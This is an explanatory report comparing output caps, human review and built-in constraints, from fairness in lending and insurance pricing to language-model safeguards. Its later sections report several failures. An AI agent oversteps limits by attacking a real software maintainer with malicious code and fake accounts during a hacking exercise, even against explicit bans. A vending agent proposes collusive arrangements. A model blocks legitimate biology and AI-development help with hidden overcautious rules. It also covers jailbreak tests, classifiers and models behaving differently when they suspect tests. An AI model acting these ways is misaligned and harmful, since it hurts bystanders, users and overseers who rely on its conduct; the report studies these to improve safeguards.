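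2. Train a classifier as usual, with a cost of 1 for each mistake. It approves 60% of group A and 40% of an equally large group B, so both are 10 points from the overall rate of 50%.
3. Change the costs. Approving someone from B now earns a credit of 0.2, and approving someone from A incurs a charge of 0.2. For an applicant from B with a 45% chance of repaying, the expected cost of refusal is 0.45 and that of approval is 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, so approval becomes the better choice.
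4. Retrain with the new costs, measure the gap again and adjust the credits and charges, which work like the Lagrangian multiplier.
5. Stop when further changes would gain almost nothing, keep all the classifiers, and pick one at random for each applicant.

The random choice in the last step improves accuracy. In the three-model example, using A for 60% of applicants and C for the rest gives an average harm of 6 and an average error of 6.6, lower than B's 8. But two people with identical files may get different answers, which a lender would struggle to justify to the one it refused.

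The finished classifiers don't need an applicant's group as an input. Without it, they can raise group B's approval rate only through inputs that correlate with group membership, so the method uses proxies by design.

The user also has to choose a definition of fairness. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. Equalised odds requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay, and among people who would not. If 90% of one group would repay and 80% of the other, a lender with perfect foresight would satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity.

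The method is now available in free toolkits such as AIF360. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such tools, warns that the gap between two groups can be up to twice the allowed difference the user enters. In the lender's case, a setting of two points permits a gap of up to four.

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in insurance* (Hu and Boumezoued, 2025), a white paper from the actuarial firm Milliman, applies the method to about 30,000 French motor policies. The method brought the error rates for men and women closer together and lowered AUC by about 0.02. The paper also tests a simpler technique, reweighting the training data, on 30,000 credit card customers. If 20 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women defaulted, each man's default counts as 0.75 and each woman's as 1.5, so that both groups appear to have 15 defaults. The same rule sets the weights for customers who repaid. Reweighting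 reduced the largest gap between the distributions of men's and women's scores from 0.14 to 0.02, and AUC stayed at 0.72.

### Restricting what a learning system may choose

Some pricing systems learn by offering prices and recording what sells. A firm can give such a system a fixed menu, say £100, £120 and £150, so that it never tries £200. For a continuous range, the system can produce a number s between 0 and 1, which a formula turns into a price:

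price = 80 + 70 × s

Every possible s gives a price between £80 and £150, during training as well as afterwards.

Building the limit into the model avoids a problem with caps applied outside it. If the system sets a price of £200 and an outside cap lowers it to £150, the sales made at £150 may be recorded as sales made at £200. The system would then learn that customers hardly mind high prices.

But a menu restricts only the choices its designers thought to list. A system that cannot charge a risky driver more than £150 may learn to offer no quote, if it has that option. A limit on each step can also permit a harmful series of steps, such as small daily rent rises, unless the allowed prices depend on what the customer paid before.

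### A price and a fee

Consider a firm that charges a price and a separate fee. It would have 100 customers if both were zero, and it loses one for every pound it adds to the total:

profit = (price + fee) × (100 − price − fee)

Profit depends only on the total and is highest when the total is £50. The firm starts with a price of £40 and a fee of £10.

| Limit | Price | Fee | Customer pays | Profit |
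|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £40 | £10 | £50 | £2,500 |
| Price capped at £30 afterwards, fee unchanged | £30 | £10 | £40 | £2,400 |
| Price limited to £30 in the optimisation, fee free to change | £30 | £20 | £50 | £2,500 |
| Total limited to £40 in the optimisation | £30 | £10 | £40 | £2,400 |

Applying the cap to the price afterwards saves each customer £10, but only as long as nobody recalculates the fee. If the optimiser takes the cap into account and is allowed to change the fee, it raises the fee to £20 and the customer saves nothing. Limiting the total of price and fee prevents this, however the total is split.

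How well a built-in constraint works therefore depends on the quantity it limits. The Lagrange multiplier can help expose a bad choice. It is zero for the limit on the price, because relaxing that limit would earn the firm nothing. It is 20 for the limit on the total, because each extra pound the firm could charge would add about £20 to its profit. If prices are at a limit whose multiplier is zero, an auditor should look for another charge that has risen instead.

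Fairness limits can fail in the same way. An insurer may train its claims model to predict the same average cost for two groups, then use a propensity model to add a larger margin for the group that shops around less. Huang and Hooker cite research showing that price optimisation can undo fairness built into the cost model.

Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026), in *Learning Fair Demand Models*, compare limits on the error in predicting each group's demand, the prices the groups pay, and the share of each group that buys. In their basic model, a seller that already has its best estimates can equalise the prediction errors only by making the more accurate estimate worse. It can overstate that group's sensitivity to price, which lowers the group's price, or understate it, which raises the price. Both satisfy the limit equally well. If the seller picks one at random, tightening the limit at first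 makes consumers worse off on average.

The stage at which the firm applies the limit matters too. In a case study on vaccines against tick-borne encephalitis, Elmachtoub and colleagues wanted similar shares of richer and poorer people to buy. Imposing this goal when setting prices was better for both the seller and consumers than imposing it when estimating demand. With other fairness criteria, neither stage was clearly better.

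### What a built-in limit costs

Changing a built-in limit means retraining the model, testing it and getting it approved again, whereas an insurer can change an outside cap from 50% to 40% by editing one number. The training itself may add little time, since the Lagrangian method took about 5% longer per run than a fixed penalty in one of Ramirez and colleagues' tests and under 2% longer in another. Obtaining the data can be harder, because most fairness constraints require knowing the group of each person in the training data, and many firms do not collect that information. To test life insurers' models for racial bias, Colorado prescribes a statistical method for guessing race from names and locations, according to Hu and Boumezoued.

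If the limit lowers the model's AUC by 0.02, then out of 100 pairs of one driver who claims and one who doesn't, the model puts about two more in the wrong order. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports modelling by Fei Huang in which even losses of under 1% in accuracy had disproportionate financial consequences for both insurers and customers. Firms may also respond to the limit by investing less in accuracy. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites research showing that a requirement for equal outcomes can, for this reason, leave everyone worse off, including the group it was meant to protect.

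A limit that holds on the training data may fail on new applicants. If a lender approves about half of 1,000 training applicants in each of two groups and measures a gap of 2 percentage points, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points, so the true gap could be over 6 points. The applicants may also change, for instance when a recession hits one group harder. The lender can set a stricter limit in training than it needs, check the gap on data not used in training, and keep measuring it after launch. Monotonic constraints and restricted menus avoid this problem because they hold for every possible applicant.

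The hardest harms to prevent are those that nobody can write as a formula. An insurer's data doesn't record whether a driver is desperate, so the insurer cannot tell its model to ignore desperation. If the insurer limits its margin on every driver, it at least doesn't have to identify the ones the limit is meant to protect.

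## Choosing between output limits and constraints inside the model

### Why an optimiser finds unethical strategies

In January 2018 The Sun reported that several British motor insurers quoted noticeably more for a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith than for one called John Smith, with all other details the same. A pricing system could do this without anyone intending it if it tries thousands of ways of turning customers' data into quotes and keeps the one that looks most profitable.

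*An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to argue for building ethical limits into the search itself. In the paper, a strategy is a complete rule for setting quotes, and it is unethical if customers, regulators or others might punish the firm on finding out, for example with fines or a boycott. The optimiser counts the extra revenue but not the possible penalty, so it overestimates the value of unethical strategies. A search for the strategy with the highest estimated value therefore picks unethical ones more often than their share of the available strategies would predict.

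The unethical odds ratio, written Υ (capital upsilon), measures how much more often:

Υ = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [η ÷ (1 − η)]

Here η (eta) is the share of available strategies that are unethical, and p is the chance that the optimiser picks one of them. A ratio of 1 means the optimiser is no worse than a random choice. If 5% of strategies are unethical, the odds of picking one at random are 1 to 19. A ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 19, so the optimiser picks an unethical strategy 10 times in 29, or about 35% of the time. If only 1% are unethical, the same ratio gives about 9%. The value of 10 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the ratio for a real insurer.

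### Thin and fat tails

The ratio depends on how strategies' returns are distributed, especially on how common very high returns are. Suppose returns follow a normal distribution, and unethical returns have the same average as ethical ones but a standard deviation 20% larger. A return at least four standard deviations above the average is then about 14 times as likely from an unethical strategy as from an ethical one. At five standard deviations, it is about 54 times as likely. The more strategies the optimiser tries, the higher the best return will be, so the ratio keeps growing. With thin-tailed returns like these, an optimiser with enough strategies to choose from is almost certain to pick an unethical one, however few there are.

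In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme returns are more common and the ratio levels off at

Υ = (1 + γ)^ν

where γ (gamma) is the extra variability of unethical returns, and ν (nu) is lower when the tail is fatter. With ν at 7, unethical returns that vary 5% more give a ratio of about 1.4, and returns that vary 50% more give about 17. In the 2019 draft of the paper, Beale and colleagues simulated searches through 10,000 strategies, 10% of them unethical. The unethical returns were about half a standard deviation higher on average and varied 20% more. The best strategy was unethical 87% of the time with normal returns and 50% of the time with a fatter-tailed distribution.

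Fat-tailed returns are not enough to reassure a firm, because the formula assumes that ethical and unethical returns have tails of the same shape. According to the draft, if the unethical tail is fatter, a large enough search is again almost certain to select an unethical strategy. Research on Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, points to a similar risk. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error in a measure has a fatter tail than the goal, a higher score can go with a worse result among the top-scoring choices. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors in the rewards used to train language models can leave the result no better than with no optimisation.

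Beale and colleagues call their model deliberately oversimplified, and two of its assumptions matter a great deal. It treats the return of each strategy as an independent draw, but a strategy that charges everyone £1 more is nearly the same as the one before it. A million such variants may amount to a few hundred distinct strategies, which weakens the claim that a bad choice is almost certain. The model also assumes that unethical strategies earn about as much as ethical ones after penalties, so they look better before penalties are counted. But many unethical strategies are bad business. An insurer that overcharges Mohammed Smith may lose him to a rival. If unethical strategies have no advantage in average return or variability, the ratio is 1.

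Some experimental evidence supports the principle. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. Misleading or harmful content became more common in nine cases out of ten. The largest increase was in one model's posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, an odds ratio of about 3. In the other model's posts, disinformation fell under one of the two training methods, with an odds ratio of about 0.7. These ratios are far below 10, but the training involved choosing between only two messages at a time, while a pricing system may compare millions of strategies.

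### Adding a reviewer

The paper has no formula for a person who checks the optimiser's choice. The calculation that follows is an extension of the model and does not come from Beale and colleagues. Suppose a reviewer rejects a share d of the unethical strategies and never rejects a good one. After each rejection the optimiser picks again at the same odds. Then

final odds = original odds × (1 − d)

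At the odds of 10 to 19, 100 of every 290 picks are unethical. A reviewer who catches half of those lets through the other 50 along with the 190 acceptable picks, so 21% of what gets through is unethical. To bring that back to 5%, the reviewer has to catch 90%. Airport screeners found 79% of the prohibited items in covert tests, and a reviewer with that catch rate would leave about 10%. In general, a reviewer needs a catch rate of 1 − 1/Υ to cancel the effect of the optimiser, so a ratio of 100 requires 99%.

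These figures still overstate the reviewer's effectiveness. After a rejection, a real optimiser offers its next-best strategy, often a slight variation on the last, rather than picking again at random. If the reviewer has a one-in-two chance of catching each version, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the first four will get through. Reviewers also reject some ethical strategies. If this reviewer rejects 20% of them, the share of unethical final choices rises from 21% to 25%.

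The same arithmetic applies to built-in constraints. Suppose a constraint removes 90% of the unethical strategies before the search starts, and the ratio stays at 10. That leaves 0.5 unethical strategies for every 95 ethical ones, and the optimiser picks an unethical one 5% of the time, the same as with a reviewer who catches 90%. The principle therefore shows that either safeguard has to be nearly complete, but not that a constraint is better than a reviewer with the same catch rate. A reviewer can get tired, unlike a constraint, but may notice an abuse that nobody thought to list.

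Including the expected penalty in the objective takes away the advantage of unethical strategies instead of removing some of them. If the firm estimates every penalty correctly, the ratio falls to 1 and the share to 5% before any review. A reviewer with a catch rate of 50% would then reduce the share to 2.6%. But a firm that expects never to be found out will set the penalty at zero, and the optimiser will behave as before.

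Beale and colleagues also recommend ranking a sample of strategies by apparent return and having a person carefully inspect the top ones, because those are the most likely to be unethical and the most likely to be used. This is a much better use of a reviewer's time than reading individual quotes, where bias is hard to spot. Inspectors should be careful about extrapolating from what they find, though, because in the simulation where the single best strategy was unethical 87% of the time, only 39% of the top 200 were.

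### Correcting the output or constraining the training

Fairness researchers have compared the two approaches more directly, and much of their evidence favours correcting the output.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the basic method, which sets a different cutoff for each group. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores 600 or more, and that 80% of the people in group A who would repay reach that score, but only 60% of those in group B. The lender could raise the cutoff for A to 620 and lower it for B to 580, so that it approves 70% of the people who would repay in each group. If it also wants to approve the same share of each group's defaulters, it may have to decide some borderline cases at random. The lender needs past records of scores, groups and repayments to set the cutoffs. After that it needs only each applicant's score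 and group, and it never has to retrain the model.

Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is already the best possible estimate of each person's chance of repaying, well-chosen cutoffs give the most accurate decisions that meet the fairness requirement.

Real scores fall short of that, and *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly the correction can then fail. In a hypothetical population, group membership alone predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time, and an applicant's financial record does so 90% of the time. A model trained only for accuracy, with yes or no as its output, will use the group and ignore the record. Its answers then depend only on the group, so a correction that must treat both groups' good payers alike can do no better than a coin toss. A model trained under the fairness limit would use the record and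 be right 90% of the time.

The failure occurs because the model discards useful information before the correction starts. A score that combined both facts would have kept that information, although a model restricted to very few inputs can lose it even when it produces a score. Woodworth and colleagues recommended both training the model under an approximate limit and then correcting its outputs with fresh data. They also proved that the ideal version of the training step is computationally intractable in general.

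Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for this failure in real data and did not find it. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, using 20 combinations of ordinary and fairness-aware methods. Earlier comparisons had often put output correction at a disadvantage, because the rival method started from a better model or had to meet a looser limit. To account for differences in the starting models, they took each constrained model and chose new group cutoffs purely for accuracy, which showed how good its underlying scores were. They then took the most accurate model on each dataset and corrected its outputs to every level of fairness. The corrected model matched or beat all the others at every level, within the margin of error. One popular form of constrained training also took about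 ten times as long as ordinary training.

Hardt helped invent the method he was testing, but the code is public and the comparison is unusually large. The comparison's limits matter more than his involvement. It covers only data in tables, where ordinary models already produce very good scores, and only one kind of fairness, equal error rates. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model came from a fairness-aware method, so the cutoffs sometimes corrected scores that already reflected fairness work done before or during training.

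Later work has not settled which approach is better. An overview, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), repeats the older view that constrained training typically gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and recommends output correction mainly for systems already in use. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested both on models trained with artificial records made to protect privacy. It found output correction the most reliable, though one of the three correction methods tested gave erratic results.

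*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tests a standard tool for setting group cutoffs on eight cases, including lending, health care and education. The tool narrowed the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions for 9 of the 14 models where that gap had been more than 20 percentage points. It widened the gap for 3 of the 4 models where it had been less than 5 points, although the largest increase was only from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Most of the failures among the 14 models with large gaps came from measuring tiny groups. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, 13 of the 14 improved.

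One of Narla's successful corrections is more worrying than the failures. A model of consumer loans had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction the ratio was almost exactly 1, because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4%. Only 20% defaulted. Part of the rise came from a change in the tool's optimisation target, but a lender that checked only the ratio would have judged the correction a success while refusing far too many people at every income level. Narla did not test constrained training on the same data, so the study shows the risk of careless cutoffs but does not contradict Cruz and Hardt's comparison.

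### The legal problem with group cutoffs

A lender with separate cutoffs treats two people with the same score differently because of their race or sex. American credit law calls this disparate treatment, and *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) explains that no business reason can excuse it. A neutral rule that hurts one group more has a disparate impact, which is easier to defend. The lender can argue that the rule predicts repayment, provided that no less discriminatory alternative is available. US law also bans "race norming", the use of different cutoff scores for protected groups on employment tests. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) lists this ban among the rules relevant to adjusting cutoffs.

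American lenders therefore usually keep race and sex out of their models altogether, although *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) warns that this may not prevent disparate impact. The rules can block even a correction that makes the scores more accurate. In an audit of an online lender, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) found that adding race and gender to the risk model would have removed the gaps in pricing between equally creditworthy groups, but that using such a model would be illegal. (It would also have raised Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 points, so a more accurate price is not always a kinder one.)

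Constrained training can leave group membership out of the final decision, so it is easier to reconcile with a ban on considering race, though the model may still be unlawful. Output correction can also work without knowing anyone's group, as *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) shows, but it then has to estimate the group from other data, which brings back the proxies that lenders try to avoid. The law on disparate impact may also change. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes attacks on the doctrine and suggests that a new regulation alone could change its place in credit law, so a lender should check the current rules before choosing either method.

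None of this is a problem for a limit that applies to everyone alike, such as a cap on an insurer's margin.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, complained that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised and, according to the Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, blocked the words "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" instead of retraining the model. In 2023, PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* reported that the app still could not find pictures of gorillas.

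Google's block on the label "gorilla" reliably stopped a cruel insult, and much faster than Google could have collected new pictures and retrained the model. Users lost little, since few people need to search their photos for gorillas. A hospital could not handle a faulty diagnosis this way, because removing the diagnosis from the system would leave patients who have the disease untreated.

But blocking three words prevents only those three labels. If the model recognised dark-skinned faces poorly, it could have gone on making less notorious mistakes about the same people, such as leaving them out of an album. The block also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the model has improved. Google can check the raw labels, but it has little reason to hurry once the complaints stop.

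It is unclear whether the block is still in place. The Museum of Failure's undated page says it lasted nearly a decade. The 2023 result may not describe today's app, because Google has since introduced a search tool based on its Gemini models. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reported in March that users would get a simple switch back to the classic version. Google does still block some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) found in August that both versions refused searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana", even where the drug is legal, while some alternative terms still worked.

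### How to choose

The firm should first ask whether the system can adapt to the limit. A photo classifier will not produce a new offensive label because an old one has been blocked, so an output block is fairly safe. A system that pursues profit may adopt other methods that the limit does not cover. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulation in which an AI agent ran a vending business. The agent identified price fixing as a possible breach of US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up products between sellers. A filter for price agreements would probably have missed those proposals.

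Combining two safeguards helps most when they miss different things. If a constraint removes half of the unethical strategies available to the optimiser that picks one 35% of the time, its rate of unethical choices falls to about 21%. A reviewer who catches half of the rest lowers the rate to about 12%, but a reviewer who can spot only the strategies that the constraint has already removed leaves it at 21%. Two corrections for the same fairness gap seem to overlap in this way. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined constrained training with output correction on two datasets, and the results generally fell between those of the two methods used separately.

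| | Cap, floor or block | Human override | Built-in constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of introduction | Hours or days | Weeks, to hire and train reviewers | Weeks or months, to retrain and test |
| Coverage | Every output, but only the quantity or word it names | Only the cases that reach a reviewer | Every output, but only harms that someone can measure |
| Auditability | Easy if the firm keeps the raw output | Hard, because it takes planted errors and expert re-checks | Easy for a fixed menu of prices, harder for a fairness limit, which needs data on groups |
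| Adaptation by the optimiser | The system or its owner can move the charge elsewhere | Repeated attempts find what reviewers miss | The system exploits whatever the limit leaves out |
| Rare cases | Stops extreme values, whatever caused them | The best choice, if the reviewer has facts the model lacks | Weak where the training data hold few examples |
| Reversibility | One edit removes it, so anyone with access can quietly weaken it | A reviewer can reverse one decision without affecting others | Needs another round of training and approval |
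| When to add another safeguard | Add a constraint on the total charge if the firm can recover the money through fees | Add a cap if serious harm can occur before anyone reads the file | Add a cap against data faults, and reviewers for harms that nobody can write as a formula |

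## Output filters, trained behaviour and human approval in language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, produce text instead of a price or a score. AI laboratories limit them with the safeguards that insurers and lenders use. They build in a constraint by training the model to refuse harmful requests. They also limit its output with filters, in which a second model scores the text and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. When a model works as an agent, running commands or changing files on someone's computer, the software can ask a person to approve each action first.

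### Training a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. That alone gives it no reason to turn down a request for help with a weapon, so developers train it further on feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate reward model then learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices:

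chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a refusal scores two points more than a helpful answer to a dangerous question, the formula predicts that people would prefer the refusal 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to

maximise average score − c × drift

where drift measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, and c is a fixed penalty that keeps it from chasing high scores with strange text.

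Written principles can replace much of the human rating. Developers write rules in ordinary language, and a model uses them to criticise and rewrite its answers, or to choose between pairs of answers. The results become training data. A single rule can thus shape replies to thousands of requests that nobody has rated, but the model still has to generalise from its training examples to situations unlike any of them.

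Training a language model makes harmful answers rarer but doesn't rule them out. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company trains its model Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, and adds filters because the training can fail. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that surveys such filters, reports that Anthropic tested them on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training. Without the filters, 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 4.4% with them. Because the test used only jailbreaks, these rates don't show how often Claude refuses a plainly worded harmful request.

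### Where to set a filter's threshold

Suppose a laboratory receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 harmful requests, misses five and blocks about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

Such a filter is worth having if stopping one harmful answer matters more than refusing ten or eleven harmless requests. This is clearly true for nerve gas but doubtful for bad language. A block is also weak evidence against the user. If each blocked request came from a different account and the laboratory suspended all those accounts, over 90% of the suspended users would have done nothing wrong.

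Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more and more harmless ones. The middle row of this table shows the filter just described, and the other two rows are invented for comparison.

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 100 | – |
| Medium | 95 | 1,000 | 60 |
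| Low | 99 | 10,000 | 2,250 |

Real filters have become much less intrusive. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The new version refuses about 0.05% of harmless queries and adds roughly 1% to computation.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from checking in two stages. A classifier that needs little computation reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that needs more. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one only leads to a second check. In one design tested by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first classifier used about a third as much computation as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic, so together they used about 43%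 as much as running the second on everything (33% + 10%). The final design uses a probe for the first stage. This is a simple formula applied to numbers that the language model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, traces the two-stage idea to a 2001 method of finding objects in pictures.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how often the new system would refuse by running it in "shadow" mode, in which it scored real traffic but blocked nothing. It flagged 0.05% of that traffic. A lender could test a new rule the same way before letting it refuse anyone. People also spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to defeat the system and found one serious weakness. Earlier testers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. The new rate is about a quarter of the old one, but it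 is very uncertain because it is based on one discovery.

A filter can only block text that it checks before the text reaches the user. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes runs its more thorough safety check in the background to avoid delaying the user. A background check can lead to a suspended account, but the user may already have received the answer. OpenAI also monitors all tool use by its Astra model outside the company. It acknowledges that this takes significant computing power, but gives no figure in that description.

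### Who gets blocked

A filter with a low average refusal rate can still wrongly refuse a small group of users often. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 500 of a million requests. If biologists sent 5,000 of the million and received 400 of the wrong refusals, the filter wrongly refused 8% of their requests and 0.01% of everyone else's.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, accepting the burden on biologists because it considered the possible misuse catastrophic. A less capable model answered the blocked questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93% to 56% when its safeguards were on. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August but kept blocking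 riskier fields such as virology.

When the harm is irreversible, it is reasonable to launch with a strict filter and loosen it later, provided that users know about the filter. They can hardly appeal against a restriction they cannot see. Fable 5 also had hidden restrictions on helping people develop advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restrictions visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

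### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approved requests without checking them. However, a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off.

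Anthropic tested whether users were paying attention to approval requests by having an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring, and none of the dangerous commands ran. They rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. A classifier judging the same commands blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that fatigue added to automation bias.

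The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both checks would have caught 943 out of 1,053, or 89.6%.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, so real programmers may be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product, and its business customers on the new setting complete about 25% more code changes. The company's data from real use also support the classifier but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

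In response, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most other Claude apps. The classifier lets safe actions through without asking the user and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

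This classifier also works in two stages. In an early test, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With 8.5% of harmless actions blocked, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks and start interrupting the user again after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real incidents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%.

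The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they cannot influence the result. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

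Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. Its figures suggest that their attention is most useful when Claude presents a plan for approval instead of a single command. Users reject 39% of these plans. They can compare a plan with what they wanted, and plans come up far less often than commands.

### An attack that training did not prevent

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual filters against hacking were off, so preventing an attack on outsiders depended largely on the model's training. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's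 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that this caused no real-world harm.

The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. To test whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) replayed the incident offline. During long tasks, software periodically summarises an agent's work, and the agent continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue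 or asked it about the target.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its attack rate did not change. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, and the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. The ban was therefore much more effective than the facts about the victim, but not reliable.

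Järviniemi and colleagues think the model used a form of motivated reasoning. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to finish its task. They suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

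Asking a model whether an action is wrong is a poor test of whether it will take that action. Anyone relying on trained behaviour needs to observe the model on long, difficult tasks where breaking a rule would help.

The researchers did this in a second experiment, with eight models and 100 simulated hacking exercises.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its written reasoning when it did not |
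|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. Better training may be the reason, but these models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The lower attack rate may therefore not reflect how the newer models behave when they don't suspect a test, just as airport screeners who learn to recognise planted images may do better on tests than in ordinary work.

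OpenAI's models attacked more often with each version, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. However, Astra's reasoning described the results of its commands as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might act differently in a real system. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack seemed impractical, so a more capable model might have carried it out.

### What carries over from prices and loans

Unlike a renewal price, a written answer has no single number to cap. A filter can score the text, but a threshold limits only the score, so a harmful answer that scores low still gets through. An answer can't be clipped, just as an account suspension can't, so the laboratory has to block the text, refer it to a person or pass the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with biology questions. The last option is closest to a cap because it limits how expert the answer can be. Smoothing has no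 obvious equivalent for written answers.

Deciding what counts as an error is also harder with language models. A lender can eventually see whether a borrower repaid, but the developer of a language model will seldom find out whether a chemistry question came from a student or a poisoner. The methods for testing human reviewers apply almost unchanged. Anthropic's dangerous commands, for example, were seeded cases, meaning that they were deliberately planted.

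Agents are easier to limit than chatbots in one respect, because some of their actions involve numbers or fixed lists. A firm can cap how much money an agent spends or how many files it deletes in an hour, and can let it connect only to approved computers. These limits do not depend on the model's judgement. If AISI had run its exercise on a closed network, Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer, whatever its reasoning. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

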